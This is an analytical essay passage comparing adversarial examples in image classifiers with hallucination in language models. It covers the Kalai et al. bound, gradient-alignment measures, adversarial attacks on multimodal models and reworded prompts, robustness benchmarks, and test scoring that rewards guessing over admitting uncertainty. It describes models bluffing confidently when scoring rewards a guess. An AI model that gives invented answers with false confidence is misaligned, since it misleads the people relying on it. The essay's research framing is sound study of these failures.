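Nearly every machine error conflicts with an accepted answer, including when a spam filter discards an invoice. Adding confidence to the description helps less than it seems to, because the confidence has a different origin in each case. Google's service gave "dog" a score of 91% because LabSix had searched for changes that would raise that score, whereas nobody had optimised ChatGPT's assurance that *Varghese* existed.

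Fitting a model to data also produces correct answers, so it cannot by itself explain wrong ones. But it does give a practical reason for a single category. When a hand-written program fails, an engineer can usually find the faulty instruction and correct it. No such instruction produced the "dog" label or *Varghese*, so in both cases developers have to retrain the model or put safeguards around it.

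The premise about guidance covers two different situations. Schwartz wanted a precedent that the legal record did not contain, so nothing in the training text could have settled which case to name. Photographs of skiers and dogs, by contrast, are plentiful. They give a model little information about pictures that someone has altered in a carefully chosen direction, but if Ilyas and colleagues are right, training on them strongly encourages the model to rely on the fragile patterns that LabSix's kind of attack exploits. Popular misconceptions are also a problem for the premise, because a model that credits Edison with inventing the light bulb has had plenty of guidance that was wrong.

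### From judging statements to producing them

The best formal support for a single category is a theorem about language models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucinations "originate simply as errors in binary classification". They reason that to avoid ever producing a false statement, a model must in effect be able to tell false statements from true ones. The theorem extends an earlier result by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which covered only facts that follow no pattern.

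Divide all plausible statements into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors, and suppose that the training text contains only valid statements. This assumption favours the model, since real training text contains falsehoods. Now set a test in which half the statements come from the training distribution and half are random picks from *E*. The language model can act as the judge. It accepts a statement if it would produce that statement with a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, and rejects it otherwise. Let *q* be the share of the test that it misjudges. Then

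rate of false output ≥ 2*q* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and the total the training distribution gives them.

The proof counts the two ways of misjudging a statement:

- **Accepting a false statement.** Each false statement makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. The model produces an accepted one with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice as much. Accepted falsehoods therefore add at least twice their share of the test to the rate of false output.
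- **Rejecting a valid statement.** Valid statements make up half the test, so twice the share of rejected valid ones equals the probability that the training distribution gives to rejected statements. The model gives rejected statements the same total, to within δ. At most |*V*|/|*E*| of that can be on valid statements, because there are |*V*| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest must be on false ones.

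Adding the two contributions gives the bound. When the model answers questions, |*V*| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question, and |*E*| becomes the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

Birthdays make a convenient example, because every question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose that a model knows the birthdays of 80% of the people it is asked about. For the other 20%, it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Each of those dates gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all, including the right ones. Those right dates make up half of 20% of the test, so *q* is 0.10. The model judges everything else correctly, and δ is zero because the model and the training distribution both give 80% of their probability to accepted answers. The bound is

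2 × 0.10 − 2/364 = 0.195.

The actual rate of false dates is 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.9%, so the bound of 19.5% is very close.

A second model gives the same birthdays correctly but answers "I don't know" for everyone else. It never gives a false date, but it still misjudges 10% of the test because it assigns no probability to the right dates for those other people. The theorem allows this because δ has risen to 0.20. The model puts all its probability on accepted answers, including "I don't know", while the training distribution puts only 80% there. A model can therefore stop hallucinating if it departs from the statistics of its training text. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable, except in base models, which have had only the initial training on text.

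"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also estimates how often a base model will invent arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The full theorem subtracts several corrections from this estimate, including (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* for *N* training examples. This correction is 11.8 percentage points for a million examples and 0.5 for a billion, so the 20% estimate is a good approximation only when the training set is very large.

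### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem shows that making things up and misjudging statements are closely related, and that causes of misclassification can also cause hallucination. Kalai and colleagues list several of these causes, including missing facts, models that fit the task badly, errors in the training data, and inputs unlike those used in training. An adversarial example could count as an extreme unfamiliar input.

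But the classifier in the theorem is the language model itself, used to decide whether statements are valid, not an image classifier. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a mislabeled photograph and an invented precedent have the same cause. It also concerns average error rates, which don't measure how easy a network is to attack. In the RobustBench results, the undefended network is far easier to attack than the best defended one, but their average error rates on unaltered images are nearly the same, at 5.2% and 6.3%.

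The theorem allows any distribution of prompts, so in principle it could cover prompts chosen by an attacker. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small because ordinary training adjusts the model until rescaling its probabilities would bring no further improvement on the training distribution, but that reasoning does not apply to prompts chosen from outside that distribution. If δ is large, the bound can fall below zero, which makes it uninformative.

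### A proposed common mechanism

Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, propose a single mechanism for adversarial fragility and hallucination. They treat an input as a list of numbers *x* and compute a second list, the gradient *g*, which gives the rate at which the model's loss would change if each number in *x* rose slightly. The loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce. They then measure how closely the two lists line up:

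*c* = |*x* · *g*| / (‖*x*‖ ‖*g*‖).

The result ranges from 0 to 1. They predict that images with a high *c* are easy to attack, prompts with a low *c* are likely to produce hallucinations, and behaviour is reliable in between.

The theory behind this borrows an inequality from quantum mechanics, in which the product of two spreads is at least 1/2. Here one spread is how much the loss's sensitivity varies among difficult inputs, and the other is the width of the band those inputs form. Training that narrows the band must eventually increase the sensitivity, which would explain adversarial fragility.

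Hallucination is harder to explain this way. Zhang and colleagues place it far from the limit, where both spreads can be large and the inequality does not force an error. At most, then, the inequality explains one of the two errors, and the rest of the argument depends on the measure *c*.

The loss also measures different things in the two settings. For images, it compares the model's output with the correct label, while for prompts it measures how well the model predicts the words of the prompt itself, before producing any answer. Although the formula is the same, a low value for a prompt and a high value for an image can't be compared on the same scale.

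The experiments give the proposal some support on images. As networks trained, *c* fell for images they classified correctly and stayed higher for those they got wrong. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned a network while masking the pixels that contributed most to *c*. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, the network classified 77.55% of images correctly under one standard attack but only 1.28% under another. After a further change to the training, accuracy was 62.71%, 36.92% and 43.29% under three attacks, so the network's robust accuracy is at most 36.92%.

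For language, they tested one model with 7 billion parameters on 500 undergraduate mathematics problems, and five other language models judged its answers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained confident but incorrect or unsupported reasoning, so many would be ordinary mathematical mistakes. A low *c* separated hallucinated from clean answers with a score of 0.694, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simpler measure, based on how far the model's top-ranked next word scored above the alternatives, reached 0.685. Each score is uncertain by about 0.1 either way, so the difference means little. In a second test, which involved choosing the best of five wordings for each of 100 problems, the two measures picked one of the top-rated wordings 83% and 81% of the time. A single change to one model that made both errors rarer would be better evidence for a common mechanism.

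*From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also connects hallucination with attacks that bypass safety training, but its "hallucination loss" measures where a model directs its attention, not whether its output is false.

A more limited proposal is that some of these failures arise from a weakness in the same component. Many models that take both images and text use an encoder, often CLIP, to turn a picture into numbers that the language model can process. *SHIELD* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) traces false reports of objects partly to this encoder. When given pictures of random noise, the model LLaVA-1.5 often reported common objects such as cars, chairs and tables. A few steps of an adversarial attack on real photographs also made its answers about objects much less accurate. Both errors can therefore start in the encoder, though not necessarily by the same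 process. This does not explain *Varghese*, which involved no picture.

### The case for two categories

The opposing argument also has several premises:

1. Researchers define adversarial vulnerability by the worst input near a given one, but measure hallucination by average behaviour on ordinary inputs.
2. An adversarial error usually has an attacker behind it.
3. A fooled classifier misreads its input, while a hallucinating language model produces content with no input to misread.
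4. Different measures and remedies apply to the two errors.

The contrast between worst and average cases describes common practice, but nothing prevents researchers from measuring either error both ways. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write the attacker's task for a model that answers in text as

δ* = the δ with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε that maximises −Σ log P(*yₜ* | earlier words, *x* + δ, prompt).

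The attacker looks for the change δ to the picture *x* that makes the correct answer *y* least likely, without changing any value by more than ε. Here *y* is taken one piece of text at a time, and δ is unrelated to the calibration term in the theorem. The search is the usual one for an adversarial example, but the result can be a fluent false sentence instead of a wrong label.

Attackers can also search for wording that makes a model hallucinate. *The Illusionist's Prompt* (2025) rewords questions while keeping a similar meaning and reports increases of up to 68.57% in a score for factual hallucination. Some of the added errors may reflect changes in the question, because the rewordings were not exact equivalents. In the multiple-choice test, their average similarity to the originals was 0.67, compared with 0.07 for random prompts.

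The premise about attackers concerns where an input came from, and the same picture can produce the same label whoever made it. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) treats hallucination as a security weakness, because attackers can trigger or amplify false output with prompts or planted documents. But an attacker does make a model's remaining errors matter more. Suppose a model fails on 1% of inputs. If a hundred ordinary users make one request each, they will see about one failure in total. An attacker who can find the weak inputs may cause a failure every time, so a failure rate that is acceptable for ordinary use can provide no protection against attack.

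The distinction between misreading and inventing works for the skiers and *Varghese*, but not for hallucinations in general. Kalai and colleagues asked a language model, DeepSeek-V3, how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". In ten tries it answered 2 or 3, although the word contains one D. They class this error as an intrinsic hallucination. The prompt contained the full word, so the error looks much more like misreading than inventing.

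Researchers also use "hallucination" for plain errors of perception. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested whether CLIP alone could tell if particular objects were in an image. It found 83.33% accuracy and interprets the errors as hallucination within the encoder. LLaVA, which uses CLIP as its encoder, scored 91.33% on the same images and objects. In this test, CLIP matches an image to one of two descriptions without generating text, which is close to what Google's classifier did.

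### Whether a remedy for one error helps with the other

If the errors were one defect, a treatment for either should usually reduce both. Malik and colleagues provide a direct test of this for models that take images. They measured the accuracy of several models under attack and also tested them on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an unaltered photograph. POPE's score, F1, combines two shares: *P*, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and *R*, the share of objects really in the pictures that the model reports:

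F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The table compares F1 with accuracy on general questions about pictures, both on unaltered images and under the strongest attack, which could change each colour value by 8/255.

| Model | Object questions (F1) | General questions, unaltered images | General questions, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP encoder | 86.35 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE, a defended version of CLIP | 77.06 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
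| Sim-CLIP, another defended version | 74.33 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| Robust encoder trained on web-scale data | 83.42 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same encoder, with adversarial training of the whole system | 84.80 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The undefended model did best on ordinary questions about objects and worst under attack, where it answered none correctly. Adversarial training of the encoder therefore did not fix object hallucination. Malik and colleagues conclude that robust training improves the model's ability to recognize what is in the picture, but their results support this only in comparisons among defended models.

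The last two rows are the best evidence that a remedy can transfer. Both models use the same encoder, and adversarial training in the later stage raised F1 on object questions by 1.38 points. General accuracy on unaltered images fell by 2.5 points, so the gain was not part of an overall improvement. The effect was small and depended on starting with a robust encoder. The same training reduced the accuracy of a model with the standard encoder from 54.5% to 36.5% on unaltered images, and its accuracy under attack stayed at zero.

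F1 falls when a model misses an object as well as when it invents one. *Robust CLIP* (2024) gives an example in which a model with another adversarially trained encoder answered "No" when asked about the many people clearly visible in a photograph. The paper counts this answer as a hallucination, although the model had added nothing. Some of the lower scores in the table could therefore reflect objects the models missed.

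Ideas from work on attacks can help in another way. For each photograph, SHIELD computes a perturbation that weakens the match between the picture and a rough caption. The model then processes the original and the attacked picture, and the program adjusts the score of each possible next word:

adjusted score = 3 × score with the original − 2 × score with the attacked picture.

Suppose "phone" and "bench" both score 2.0 with the original picture. The attack lowers "phone" to 0.5 because that word depended on the picture, but "bench" stays at 2.0 because it came mainly from language patterns. The adjusted scores are 5 for "phone" and 2 for "bench", so the program is now more likely to choose the object that is in the picture. Together with two other changes, this cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that named an absent object from 48.8% to 36.6%. The figure covers all three changes, so it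 doesn't isolate the effect of the attack. It also doesn't show that the method protects the model from attackers, since the attack is used here to find words with weak visual support.

Part of the difficulty with text is that "adversarial training" can mean different things. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), it means training on trick questions paired with good answers. In one example, a user asks for the annual report of a fictional bank, and the trained model replies that it cannot find one. This is more like teaching a student to spot false premises than searching for the worst small change to an input. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) states that adversarial training makes hallucinations rarer on adversarial or noisy inputs, which leaves open whether it helps with an ordinary request such as Schwartz's.

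Several remedies for hallucination aim to make a model decline when it lacks an answer:

- *TruthRL* (2025) trains a model with rewards for correct answers and penalties for false ones, and lets developers set the value of declining.
- Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, draw on internal signs of what a model knows. They adjust part of one layer and report about 30% to 40% less hallucination on short factual questions.
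- Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of standard tests. Of ten popular ones they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guessed would outscore one that admitted uncertainty.

Under the proposed scoring, each question includes a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, and declining is better. An answer with a 95% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.5.

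A classifier could also have a "don't know" option, and better scoring might lead it to use that option for unclear pictures. This would be weak protection against errors like labeling the picture of the skiers "dog", because LabSix's method raised the score for "dog" directly, and an attacker could use the same kind of search to push a picture past a confidence threshold.

### Six cases under four criteria

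The arguments on both sides rely on different criteria: the error's appearance, its trigger, its cause inside the model, and what would reduce it. The table applies these criteria to the two original incidents and four borderline cases. Its entries for cause are the least certain.

| Case | Symptom | Trigger | Likely cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skiers labeled "dog" | Wrong label | Perturbation found by search | Fragile patterns or overlapping features | Adversarial training |
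| *Varghese* | False text | Ordinary request | No matching fact, and training that favours an answer | A search tool, or credit for declining |
| Squirrel labeled "sea lion" | Wrong label | Unaltered photograph | Reliance on superficial cues | More varied training images |
| Car reported in random noise | False text | Meaningless picture | Encoder's bias toward common objects | Correcting that bias, or credit for declining |
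| False answer to a reworded question | False text | Rewording found by search | Sensitivity to wording | Training on varied wordings |
| Invented disease in a clinical prompt | False text | False detail in the prompt | Acceptance of a false premise | Instructions to question the prompt |

Sorting the six cases by symptom puts the squirrel and the skiers in one group and the other four in another. Sorting by trigger instead groups the skiers with the reworded question, because in both cases somebody searched for an input that would make the system fail, and the squirrel with *Varghese*, because nobody searched for one in either. A security team and a fact-checking team could therefore sort the cases differently without either being wrong.

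The likely causes suggest two looser groups. In the skiers and reworded question cases, the answer changes when it should not. In the noise picture and *Varghese* cases, the input does not supply the requested content, and the model produces something typical instead. Each group includes one picture case and one text case. The groups are also a fairly good guide to remedies, since varied or adversarial training suits the first and giving the model credit for declining to answer suits the second.

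The skiers and *Varghese* differ in every column of the table. One argument for a single category is that the reworded question connects them, because it has the same kind of trigger as the skiers and the same symptom as *Varghese*. But intermediate cases can connect very different things, as shades of orange connect red and yellow. The only description in the table's terms that fits all six cases is "wrong, with no sign of doubt", which also fits many other errors.

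### Illusion and confabulation

Calling the "dog" label an illusion and *Varghese* a confabulation is a neat version of the two-category view. The clinical analogy helps with these two incidents because it directs attention to the altered picture in one and the missing precedent in the other.

The distinction between illusion, hallucination and confabulation works less well for other cases. DeepSeek-V3's miscount of the letters in a word would be an illusion, even though the system is a language model. The car detected in random noise comes closer to a hallucination in the clinical sense, because the noise contains nothing car-like, at least nothing that people can see. A caption that mentions an absent bench could be an illusion if the encoder misread the picture, or a confabulation if the language model added a likely word, and the caption alone is not enough to tell which. LLaVA was also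 more accurate than its own CLIP encoder, so a misperception in one part of a system need not lead to a false report by the whole.

"Illusion" also suggests an error that most observers would share, as most people see the familiar visual illusions. Some adversarial examples fool many networks, but the ones that Nakkiran built to fool a single network are more like one person's quirk.

"Confabulation" has a different problem, which is that a patient who confabulates believes his account. Kalai and colleagues note that hallucination in a language model "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience", and they compare it to bluffing by a student in an exam, who knows that he is guessing. If this comparison is right, changing how tests award marks should make models guess less, whereas nobody would expect such incentives to stop a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome from confabulating.
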